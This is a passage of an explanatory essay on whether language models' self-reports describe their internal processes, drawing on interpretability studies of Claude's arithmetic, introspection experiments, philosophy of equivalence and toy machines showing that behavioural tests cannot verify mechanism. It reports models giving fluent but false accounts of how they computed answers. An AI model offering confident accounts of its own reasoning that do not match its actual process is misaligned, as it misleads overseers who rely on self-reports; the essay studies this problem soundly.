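# Accurate self-models of behaviour that misdescribe the process behind it

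## Describing what one does and describing how one does it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can give fluent answers to questions about themselves, such as which of two washing machines they would pick or how they worked out a sum. These answers are self-reports. Some describe behaviour, meaning what the model does, or would do, when it receives a certain input. Others describe mechanism, meaning the internal steps and states by which the model gets from input to output. A model can be right about its behaviour and wrong about its mechanism, and researchers who examined a model's internals found this in one very simple case.

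In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight and now outdated Anthropic model, for a one-word answer to 36 + 59. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The inside of the model looked different. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. Each new token takes one forward pass, in which the text so far enters as lists of numbers, goes through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and comes out as a probability for every possible next token. Each layer calculates something from the earlier layers' results and adds its own. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *A Polyphonic Conception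 of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares the arrangement to a jury that deliberates in relays, with a fresh panel each morning working from the notes on a communal table. Nobody presides, and no single juror ever has the whole case. The comparison is useful because it shows many small mechanisms working side by side and jointly producing the answer, rather than one procedure running from start to finish.

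A one-word answer leaves no room for written working, so the arithmetic has to happen in the activations. Multi-step computation that a model carries out internally, without writing it down, is called latent reasoning. If a system did most of its reasoning this way, its users would have little to read except its self-reports. Lindsey and colleagues give another, clearer example. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", its activations first represent Texas, a word that does not appear in the text. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

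### Two paths to 95

To trace the addition, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model out of some 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then followed which features fed which others to produce the answer, and found two main paths. One path estimated the sum's rough size, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" feeding a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify the right one.

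No step in this process moves a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The rough total already includes the ten that a schoolchild would carry. The model used the same method when the sum came up in conversation. The researchers traced back from the "95" in the exchange where Claude then described carrying, and found the same set of features.

The tracing runs on a stand-in model, so it only yields hypotheses about Claude. The researchers tested them in Claude itself by setting chosen features to the negative of their normal values. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed while the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough-size features on the inputs had the reverse effect. Suppressing "ends in 9" did not fit this pattern exactly, giving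 91 where the same logic predicts 92. But the lookup feature for 6 + 9 also turned up in quite different settings, such as predicting the year in a journal citation, where swapping it for the 9 + 9 feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

This is good evidence that two separable paths exist and matter, but weaker evidence that nothing else is involved. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

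It is also evidence about only one model. In other models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found circuits for the separate digit positions that run largely independently of one another, with carries probably determined by some further mechanism. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Dalton first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read some fact off a model's activations, in this case whether a given column receives a carry. The probes worked, so the activations contain this information, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes to match. Dalton tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations during a forward pass, but steering along the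 directions that the probes had found did not control the carry. Dalton also copied in activations from a matched problem with the opposite carry, but in 64 test pairs this never produced the answer that a changed carry should give. The model may spread the carry over many places, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones. Dalton's results don't decide between these explanations, so nobody yet knows whether "I carried the 1" would be true for Olmo.

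### Three questions about a report

Claude's explanation was fine in one sense. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying would correctly predict its answer of 95 for this sum, and its answer to every other sum it gets right. A report is *behaviourally accurate* if it lets someone correctly predict a system's outputs.

Being *mechanistically accurate* is a separate matter, and requires a correct description of the internal steps at a stated level of detail. The level has to be stated because even Claude's explanation is partly true, since the model has memorised the last digit of 6 plus 9. But the explanation is false as an account of how the model gets the tens digit.

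The third question is whether the report is *grounded*, meaning that the model gives it because the state or process it describes is present, and that the report would change if that state or process changed. If Claude has no carrying step, its report of carrying can't be grounded. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, suggests that the report came from explanations of arithmetic written by people, which the model learned to imitate. The model had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without any such guide, and it developed its own methods.

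A model can describe its own mechanism accurately without the description being grounded in that mechanism. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model gives it because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. Suppose a later model has the 2025 paper in its training data, recites the two paths when asked how it adds, and does happen to add that way. Its report would be mechanistically accurate, but the model would be repeating the paper's account, which happens to fit. If its arithmetic were retrained to work by carrying and nothing else changed, it would still recite the two paths.

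A self-report can also be grounded but have almost no predictive value. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject "thoughts" into it, then used steering to insert the activation pattern for text in capital letters. In the example he presents, the model reported an intrusion related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. With the best settings, this worked about 20% of the time. When it works, the report depends on the inserted state but gives little help in predicting how the model would answer any other question. Even then, the report may be only partly grounded. Lindsey warns that embellishments, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be made up.

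Researchers disagree about what these reports track. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that in Lindsey's design the model's state is odd in every trial with tampering and in no others, so a correct answer could come from detecting either the tampering or the oddness. It argues that models detect only the oddness. If so, a report of tampering depends on the oddness of the model's internal state rather than on the tampering itself, and is not grounded even when it is true.

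A model can behave competently without being able to describe its behaviour accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) showed this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* by fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, to choose products on behalf of invented characters. Each character had a hidden set of numerical weights on five attributes, so that "Gregor Samsa" might care more about the noise of a washing machine than its price. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. Partway through training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it stated when asked correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. Later in training the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. By then the model had what can be called a behavioural self-model, something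 that lets a system state correctly how it behaves, whatever produces the behaviour.

Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean behavioural accuracy, the match between stated weights and choices. This causes some confusion, because other work often uses the word to mean accuracy about the mechanism. They rightly treat grounding as a further requirement. As *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes, following Morris and Plunkett, a model can report an internal state accurately without the report depending on that state. In causal bypassing, an intervention makes a report correct by a path that does not run through the reported state.

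The three questions call for different kinds of access. Comparing stated weights with choices is a black-box test because it uses only inputs and outputs, including the text of a self-report, so anyone with a chat window can run it. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features is a white-box test. Such tests record or change internal states, which requires access to the model itself.

### Weak and strong equivalence

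Cognitive scientists drew this distinction long before language models existed. They start from the algorithm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines roughly as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as school addition. Different algorithms can compute the same input-output function, which is the full mapping from every input a system could receive to the output it would give. In a 1988 talk, *Rules and Representations*, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two theories "weakly equivalent" when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. Following Pylyshyn, Dawson (2013) says in *Mind, Body, World* that strong equivalence requires the same function, the same algorithm and the same architecture to run it on.

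A toy example that Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes over from the philosopher Owen Flanagan makes the difference concrete. A computer receives a number n and returns

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For the inputs 1 to 5, the product is zero and the output is just the input. For 6, the output is 126. Now suppose the program actually ends by adding (2n − n) instead of n. Every output stays the same. Flanagan thought that both formulas should then count as genuine explanations of what the computer does. Buller disagrees, because as claims about the computer they cannot both be true. Given a 6, the second program doubles it to 12 and then subtracts 6, which the first program never does. On Buller's definition, two procedures are strongly equivalent only if each intermediate state S of one has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and whenever the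 first procedure goes from S₁ to S₂, the second goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). These two programs are not strongly equivalent, because the doubled 6 in the second has no counterpart in the first.

Buller seems right about this, and the point also applies to Claude. Carrying and the two-path method give the same answers, at least for the sums Claude gets right, but they use different steps. They are therefore weakly but not strongly equivalent, and "I carried the 1" is a claim about the steps.

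Psychologists have used self-reports as evidence about the steps in people's thinking. Dawson recounts how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in work published in 1972, had people think aloud while they solved puzzles. One subject, who had to find the digits behind DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, spoke 2,186 words in twenty minutes. Newell and Simon used the transcript to write a program of 14 rules, which reproduced 75 to 80 percent of the subject's moves. The method depends on people holding the current contents of their thinking in short-term memory in a speech-like form, so that they can say them aloud with little disturbance to the thinking. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 has no similar support. Claude gave the explanation after the answer, and the tracing found other steps.

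Queloz and Beckmann argue that how a model reaches its outputs matters even when the outputs are right. They answer "indifferentists", their name for people who deny this, with the case of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but the doctor asked because the patient is unusual, and she can't tell from the model's past successes which of those cases were relevantly similar. To trust the model on a new case, she needs to know something about how it gets its answers, and the easiest way to find out is to ask it. If the reply is a textbook account of diagnosis that fits all of the model's past answers but contains nothing true about how it produced them, she has no more reason to trust the model than the benchmark gave her, though she will probably feel that she does.

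Falsely believing that 36 + 59 was added by carrying harms nobody. The question is what can go wrong when people rely on reports that are right only about behaviour, and in which situations the mistake is equally harmless.

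## Why tests of behaviour cannot tell a true account of the process from a false one

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model and found that Claude's claim to add by carrying was false. Someone who could only chat with Claude could have given it any number of addition problems without discovering this. The same problem arises whenever two mechanisms compute the same input-output function, and it is easiest to see in a machine small enough to test completely.

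### Three machines that add on a clock

Suppose a machine takes two whole numbers from 0 to 11 and returns their sum modulo 12, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. For example, 8 + 6 gives 2, just as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. There are 12 × 12 = 144 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all.

At least three different machines would pass. The table machine stores all 144 answers, finds the row for 8 and the column for 6, and reads off 2. The angle machine converts each number into an angle at 30 degrees per unit, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. It adds these to get 420, subtracts a full turn of 360, and converts the remaining 60 degrees back into 2. The subtracting machine adds 8 and 6 to get 14, checks whether the sum is 12 or more, and if so subtracts 12.

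Suppose each machine also prints, when someone asks how it works, "I add the two numbers, and if the result is 12 or more I subtract 12." This is true of the subtracting machine and false of the other two. But all three machines get all 144 answers right, and the sentence correctly predicts every one.

### The argument in steps

1. Let A and B be two systems that compute the same function f by different mechanisms. Here f covers every input the systems could receive, including questions about how they work, so it covers their self-reports too.
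2. Let r be a report that describes B's mechanism correctly and A's incorrectly.
3. A black-box test chooses some inputs x₁, …, xₙ, collects the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and calculates a score for r from these and nothing else.
4. A and B give the same outputs for the same inputs, so r gets the same score whichever of them is running.
5. Therefore no score on such a test, however high, can show that B is running rather than A, or that r is true rather than false.

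It doesn't help to choose the questions cleverly as the test goes along. The first output is the same for A and B, so the tester picks the same second question for both, and so on to the end. Randomness doesn't help either, as long as A and B give each possible output with the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A after the test are the odds before it, multiplied by

P(outputs | B) / P(outputs | A).

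This ratio is exactly 1, so the odds stay where they were.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for experiments of any kind. Suppose a rule for announcing a claim about a system's mechanism does so at most 5% of the time when the claim is false. If the claim is true of the system being tested, but false of another system that would produce exactly the same data, the rule will still announce the claim at most 5% of the time, no matter how many trials the experimenter runs.

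Behaviour can still count against a report. If the table machine printed "I ignore the second number", its answers to two sums would be enough to refute that report. Behaviour can't separate two accounts that both fit all of it, though a tester may have other reasons for favouring one mechanism, such as having seen the blueprints.

Some work on explaining language models has assumed the opposite. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out assumptions behind tests of whether an explanation is "faithful", meaning mechanistically accurate. One of them is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The clock machines are a counterexample. The paper adds that, under this assumption, a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. A method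 that correctly gave "table" for the table machine and "angles" for the angle machine would therefore count as unfaithful.

### Prediction, counterfactuals, rewording and usefulness

In the simplest black-box test of a report, the tester uses the report to predict the machine's answers, runs the machine, and counts the matches. Predictions from the clock machines' sentence match every answer on all three machines.

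A counterfactual test cannot tell a true account of the process from a false one either, because it only checks more outputs. The tester changes the input and sees whether the output matches what the explanation predicted. Suppose the table machine has just answered 2 to 8 + 6, and adds that it would have answered 11, with no subtraction, if the second number had been 3. The tester runs 8 + 3 and gets 11, but the machine has only looked up another entry in the same table of 144 answers. A counterfactual about the input is a question about f at a different point, so someone who knows all of f already knows the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) observes that researchers often intervene on the input in this way to measure whether an explanation reflects a model's decision-making process. A failure is informative, but a pass shows only that the explanation fits more of f.

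The list of 144 answers cannot confirm or refute counterfactuals about the machine's insides. "If my subtraction step had failed, I would have answered 14" is true of the subtracting machine, but the table machine has no subtraction step. To check the claim, someone has to open the machine and break part of it.

Suppose someone does, and damages one part of each machine.

- Deleting one entry from the table, say the one for 8 + 6, spoils 1 pair out of 144.
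- Making the angle machine turn 8 into 270 degrees instead of 240, wherever the 8 appears, spoils 23 pairs. There are 12 pairs with 8 in first place and 12 with 8 in second place, and 8 + 8 belongs to both groups.
- Removing the subtraction step spoils every pair whose ordinary sum is 12 or more. If the first number is 0 there are none of these, if it is 1 there is one (1 + 11), and so on up to eleven pairs when it is 11. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66.

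Although the machines were indistinguishable when they worked, they failed in completely different ways. The errors alone wouldn't identify the mechanism, because a table with the same 66 wrong entries would give the same answers as the subtracting machine with its subtraction removed. The evidence comes from knowing which part someone changed and which answers changed with it.

Another popular test is consistency. The tester rewords the question, asking for "the time six hours after 8 o'clock" instead of 8 + 6, or asks for the explanation in five different ways, and checks that the answers agree. Rewordings are more inputs, so f covers them too, and the table machine can print the same false sentence every time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the faithfulness tests they examined, all presented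 as measuring mechanistic accuracy, instead measure self-consistency because they use only outputs. They add that a pass is always provisional, since the tester may not yet have found the edit that reveals an inconsistency. The problem looks worse with the clock machines, because a tester could try every possible edit, find no inconsistency, and still have a false report.

The remaining test measures whether a report is useful to somebody else. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if observers predict the model's answers to similar questions better with it than without it, which makes "faithful" mean behaviourally accurate. An observer who has never met clock arithmetic would go from guessing to a perfect score after reading the sentence about subtracting 12, whichever machine printed it. If the table machine instead printed the truth, "I look the answer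 up in a table", she would still have to guess. So a false report can score higher than a true one. The test is fine if the aim is to help people predict the machine, but it doesn't measure whether the report describes the machine's process correctly.

Scientists face the same difficulty with their own models. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a scientist who has a model that predicts some phenomenon perfectly and an accurate explanation of how the model is organised. She could have both even if the phenomenon were organised differently from her model, because neither involved checking how the phenomenon is organised.

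*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through different proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models, and calls this an open validation problem. Consistent results from black-box proxies wouldn't solve it, because the proxies could all give the same result for the table machine's sentence and all be wrong about the machine's mechanism.

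### The self-report is also an output

Someone might object that a self-report differs from the machine's other outputs because the machine has better access to its own workings than anyone else. If so, a test that includes the text of the report might reveal the process even though the other answers can't.

Tests of behaviour cannot tell a true account of the process from a false one, because the text is the same either way. If the subtracting machine has a sensor on its subtraction step, and prints its sentence only because the sensor has detected that step, its report is grounded. The table machine has no such sensor and prints a stored sentence. Both print the same words in reply to the same question, so a tester cannot tell from the words whether the machine has a sensor.

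Now suppose the reports differ, with the table machine printing "I use angles" and the angle machine printing "I use a table". The machines no longer compute the same f, since they reply differently to one question, and a tester can tell them apart by asking it. But he still can't tell whether either reply is true, and if he believes them he will be wrong about both machines.

A self-report from a new machine could be evidence if someone had opened many others from the same factory and found that their self-reports were usually true, just as a thermometer reading is evidence once people have checked thermometers of that make. But this requires looking inside some of the machines, and the findings have to apply to the new one.

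### Block's machine

The argument needs two systems that always behave identically. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described how to build such a pair in principle, even for conversation, which is complicated enough that one could reasonably doubt such pairs exist.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. This view refines Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed replies from a person's. Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a large team with unlimited funding could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. The machine itself can then be very simple. When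 the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on.

Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He noted that two systems can also match in their counterfactual behaviour, meaning what they would have done given different inputs. His machine has a sensible reply ready for every remark the judge might have made, including questions about itself. If the judge asks why it brought up a wedding, it will type whatever the programmers thought Aunt Bertha would say, perhaps that the question reminded her of her sister. In fact, the machine brought up the wedding by searching a list, without being reminded of anything.

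Philosophers have disputed Block's conclusion about intelligence. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The argument about self-reports doesn't depend on who is right, because it assumes only that the machine produces its replies differently from Aunt Bertha, which nobody doubts.

The machine's size is a more serious problem. Block considers a rough calculation which assumes that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He also suggests ways to shrink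 the machine, such as restricting the test to the 850 words of Basic English, but admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

Logical possibility is enough for Block's purpose, but someone testing a real system's self-reports needs to worry only about machines that could exist. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who can't add sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book listing every total would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so it could not exist. Another book, about as long as a pamphlet, contains four short procedures, starting from a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums. Levesque says that a person who memorises this book has really learned to add.

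Levesque is right that size can rule out a mechanism. If a machine the size of a pamphlet adds long lists of ten-digit numbers correctly, it isn't looking up the totals. But the tester has to know the machine's size, which is a fact about its insides. Size also rules out only the huge mechanisms, so it can't distinguish between compact ones such as school addition and something like Claude's two paths. For a task as small as clock arithmetic, it can't even rule out a lookup table.

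### What timing and mistakes can give away

Cognitive psychologists usually can't observe their subjects' mental processes directly either, but they claim to find out which procedures people use. Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* explains that examining only the input-output mapping can establish weak equivalence but not strong equivalence, so psychologists also study by-products of the processing, such as how long an answer takes and which mistakes people make.

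In Saul Sternberg's memory experiments, people memorised a short list, then saw an item and said whether it had been on the list. They might search the whole list every time, or stop as soon as they find the item. Both procedures give the same answers, but they predict different reaction times. If people stop early, they check on average only half the list before saying yes, so each extra item on the list should slow a yes half as much as it slows a no. If they always search the whole list, the slowdown should be equal for both. Sternberg found that it was about equal, which favours the full search.

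Mistakes can be informative in a similar way. People who see a letter only briefly mistake E for F or L more often than they mistake F or L for E. We would expect this if people build up a letter from its strokes and sometimes miss one, because an E with a missing stroke can look like an F, while an F needs an extra stroke to look like an E.

The clock machines might leak information like this too. The subtracting machine takes an extra step on 66 of the 144 pairs, so a tester who timed the answers precisely might notice that those pairs take longer. If the machines were slightly unreliable, their mistakes would also differ. If the angle machine had a shaky dial, its mistakes would mostly be off by one hour. If the subtracting machine sometimes skipped its last step, it would occasionally answer 14, which isn't on the clock.

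This doesn't refute the argument, because the tester is now observing more than the answers. If the output includes the time taken and the frequency of each mistake, the three machines no longer compute the same function, and step 1 fails. But an engineer could restore step 1 by making the subtracting machine pause on the other 78 pairs, or by programming the table machine to imitate another machine's delays and mistakes. The argument would then apply to the enlarged outputs. Each extra observation rules out some of the rival mechanisms, but some always remain.

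Timing evidence also depends on assumptions about the process, which can be wrong. In one well-known task, people picture a map they have memorised and shift their attention from one place on it to another. They take longer when the places are further apart, which looks like evidence that the mind scans a picture at a steady speed. Liam Bannon repeated the result, then changed the instructions. People were originally told to press a button when they "arrived", and Bannon suspected that this wording led them to think the trip ought to take time. When he asked only for the compass direction of the second place from the first, distance no longer affected the times.

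Timing is probably weaker evidence about language models than about people. A forward pass runs through the same layers whether the sum is easy or hard, so the time it takes reveals little about the steps inside it. Mistakes may be more useful, since wrong answers of a kind that carrying doesn't produce would be evidence against a model's report that it carried.

Real testers also see only a sample of a system's behaviour. A better test is sometimes possible, because two mechanisms that agree on the usual inputs may disagree on unusual ones. For example, 15 + 9 is outside the range the clock machines were built for. The angle machine adds 450 and 270 degrees to get 720, drops two full turns and correctly answers 0. The subtracting machine subtracts 12 once from 24 and answers 12. The table machine has no entry for 15. A tester who knows which mechanisms are possible can look for such inputs,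 but one who picks inputs at random may easily miss the difference, which matters a good deal in safety testing. Even a tester who picks 20 pairs at random from the full list of 144 would miss the table's single deleted entry 86% of the time.

### Two noisy networks with the same behaviour

He and colleagues built two systems that behave identically despite being noisy, and measured exactly how much an internal recording adds. Each system is a network of four units, and each unit is on or off at every time step.

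In the recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, each unit reads the other three and tries to compute their parity, which means that it should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units get this right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it again two steps later. By then its starting value has reached it by three routes, one through each of the other units, while each other unit's starting value has reached it by two. In parity, two copies of the same value cancel out, so only the starting value of unit 1 survives, blurred by noise. To find out how much, He and colleagues give each unit a fidelity of 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being right, so that a unit which ignores its inputs has fidelity 0 and a perfect one has fidelity 1. The four fidelities multiply to

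0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155,

and the output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 58%.

The other network is a simple chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2. Each copy is right about 69.7% of the time, a fidelity of 0.394, and the fidelity over two copies is 0.394 × 0.394, again about 0.155. So unit 3 also equals the input about 58% of the time two steps later. He and colleagues chose the copying reliability to make the two probabilities exactly equal, whatever the starting states of the other units.

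The networks differ internally in their integrated information, written φ. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would be lost if someone cut it into parts in the least damaging way. The chain has a φ of zero because nothing feeds into unit 1, so cutting the connections into that unit loses nothing. Every cut in the recurrent network loses something. The official rule picks the cut that does the least damage per severed connection. Here, that cut removes all three inputs to the least reliable unit, which turns it into a coin toss. The loss is the probability that all four units are right, about 0.44, times log₂(2 × 0.78), about 0.64, which comes to 0.28 bits. Some theorists identify φ with consciousness, and others doubt that the theory is science. The argument here doesn't depend on that dispute, because He and colleagues use φ as a test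 case, a definite fact about a system's internal wiring that the answers don't reveal.

An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output two steps later will never learn which network is running. If she also records one interior unit, she reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, or after about four trials if she records all four units. The least informative internal recording that He and colleagues tried took 53 trials. These figures assume a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time.

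The two networks match only when the experimenter reads the output after two steps. If the experimenter follows the chain one unit further along with each step, the probability of a given output differs between the networks by up to 48 percentage points after one step and 7 after three. He and colleagues prove that, for any single delay the experimenter chooses, every network of this general kind has a feed-forward twin, with no loops and a φ of zero, that behaves identically at that delay. The twin has a separate layer for each time step, so a network of four units needs a twin of twelve units to match it at two steps. They also say that each equivalence they constructed fails under some other recording or intervention.

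### When some of the insides stay hidden

Even internal recordings can leave the process uncertain if they miss part of the system. Suppose an experimenter records only three units of a four-unit parity network. The fourth unit's reliability has no effect on what the other three do one step later, so single-step recordings can't reveal it, however many she makes. In the worst case, networks whose φ differs by 1.13 bits produce identical data. A method that gives correct 95% intervals for φ must then produce intervals that average at least 1.02 bits wide, which is 84% of the largest φ possible in a four-unit system.

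This worst case occurs only when all four units happen to be exactly equally reliable and φ jumps. Without such ties, He and colleagues get minimum widths of about 0.3 bits in the examples they calculate, still more than the whole difference between the recurrent network and the chain. Reading the recorded units a step later helps, because by then the hidden unit has influenced them.

With two hidden units, even recordings of unlimited length cannot fully identify the network. In networks where every unit reads all the others, the recorded units depend on the hidden ones only through the product of the hidden units' fidelities. Hidden fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give a product of 0.32, and so do 0.50 and 0.64. In He and colleagues' calculations, the recordings from these two networks matched to within rounding error. This leaves about a third of φ undetermined. Setting one hidden unit to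 a chosen value just once makes the two networks' recordings differ, which recording for longer would not do.

He and colleagues designed these pairs, but ordinary training also produces networks that do equally well in different ways, including networks that learn to add by different algorithms. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To see which units carried the running result, they replaced some of a network's activations with those from another sequence and checked whether the output followed the other sequence. They then looked for the smallest group of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

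The same was true of six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. All six correctly completed between 98.9% and 99.8% of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". He and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. OpenAI's own model needed three heads to carry the name, while the other five, which differed from one another only in their random training seed, each needed two. The models may not behave identically, since equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same probability for every word, but nobody could have worked out the number of heads from their scores.

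## When two descriptions of a computation really disagree

One could object that a process has no single correct description. Of the six language models that completed the sentence about Mary and John, "attention heads carry the name to the end of the sentence" is true of all six, and "two heads are enough to carry it" is true of five. A complete list of one model's calculations is true only of that model. If a report looks false at one level of detail and true at another, perhaps a critic who calls it mechanistically wrong is just using a different level.

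The objection is right that a description can leave out almost everything and still be true. A metro map that omits the streets, for example, is coarse but not false. It would be false if it showed a line between two unconnected stations, because it would then include something that doesn't exist.

Changing a part of a computation shows whether a description of it is wrong or only incomplete. A description of a mechanism identifies some internal parts and how they depend on one another, so it implies what would happen if one of those parts had a different value. If the system behaves as the description implies, the description is true at its own level, however much it omits. The prediction fails if the description includes a part that isn't there or a dependence that doesn't hold.

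### A coarse description and a false one

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends a version of this criterion and illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. For example, the correct answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces.

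The obvious procedure is to check whether the first pair matches (call the result B₁), check whether the second pair matches (B₂), and then check whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

Geiger and colleagues write down a small neural network that does this, with four inputs, two rows of four units and one output. In the first row, one unit holds input 1 minus input 2 and another holds input 2 minus input 1, with negative amounts set to zero. Both units are therefore zero exactly when inputs 1 and 2 are equal, and together they correspond to B₁. The other two units in that row correspond to B₂. The second row has no counterpart in the three-step description.

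The description is still true of the network. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. Overwriting the two B₁ units with their values from a run in which the first pair didn't match changes the answer to yes, as the description implies.

Another circuit gives the same answers as the network and also records whether the first pair matches, but it computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, without using the record. In the three-step description, the answer depends on the record. That is false of this circuit, because changing the record doesn't change the answer. As with Dalton's probes, finding the record doesn't show that anything uses it.

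Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 fails in a similar way, since it names a carrying step that the tracing did not find.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The clock machines that added modulo 12 were hypothetical, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained real networks to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The networks were small transformers, the type behind most language models. The researchers looked closely at two that got every sum right. Model A gave both inputs the same fixed attention. Model B had ordinary attention, so it could learn how much to draw on each input.

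Both models represent each number as a point on a circle. An earlier study had found networks that then add the two angles, like the angle machine, and Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Adding angles this way requires multiplying coordinates, because

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two input points, which lies inside the circle, instead of multiplying the inputs. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 8 (240 degrees) and 6 (180 degrees) is in the direction of 210 degrees. 0 + 2 gives the same answer as 8 + 6, and its midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

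This method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 8 and 2 have the same midpoint as 7 and 1, although the answers are 10 and 8. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and their midpoints are hard to tell apart.

The weak spot leaves a trace in the scores. A network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms predict these scores:

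Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, where the frequency k is a whole number that determines how the numbers are spaced around the circle. Both formulas peak at the right answer, but the Pizza formula's peak shrinks as a and b approach opposite points on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues measured this with what they call distance irrelevance. It is the average spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as Pizza predicts. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

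They also checked whether nudging the representation of *a* affects a score in the same way as nudging the representation of *b*. The two effects should match if the network just averages the representations, but generally not if it multiplies them. Their similarity was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B.

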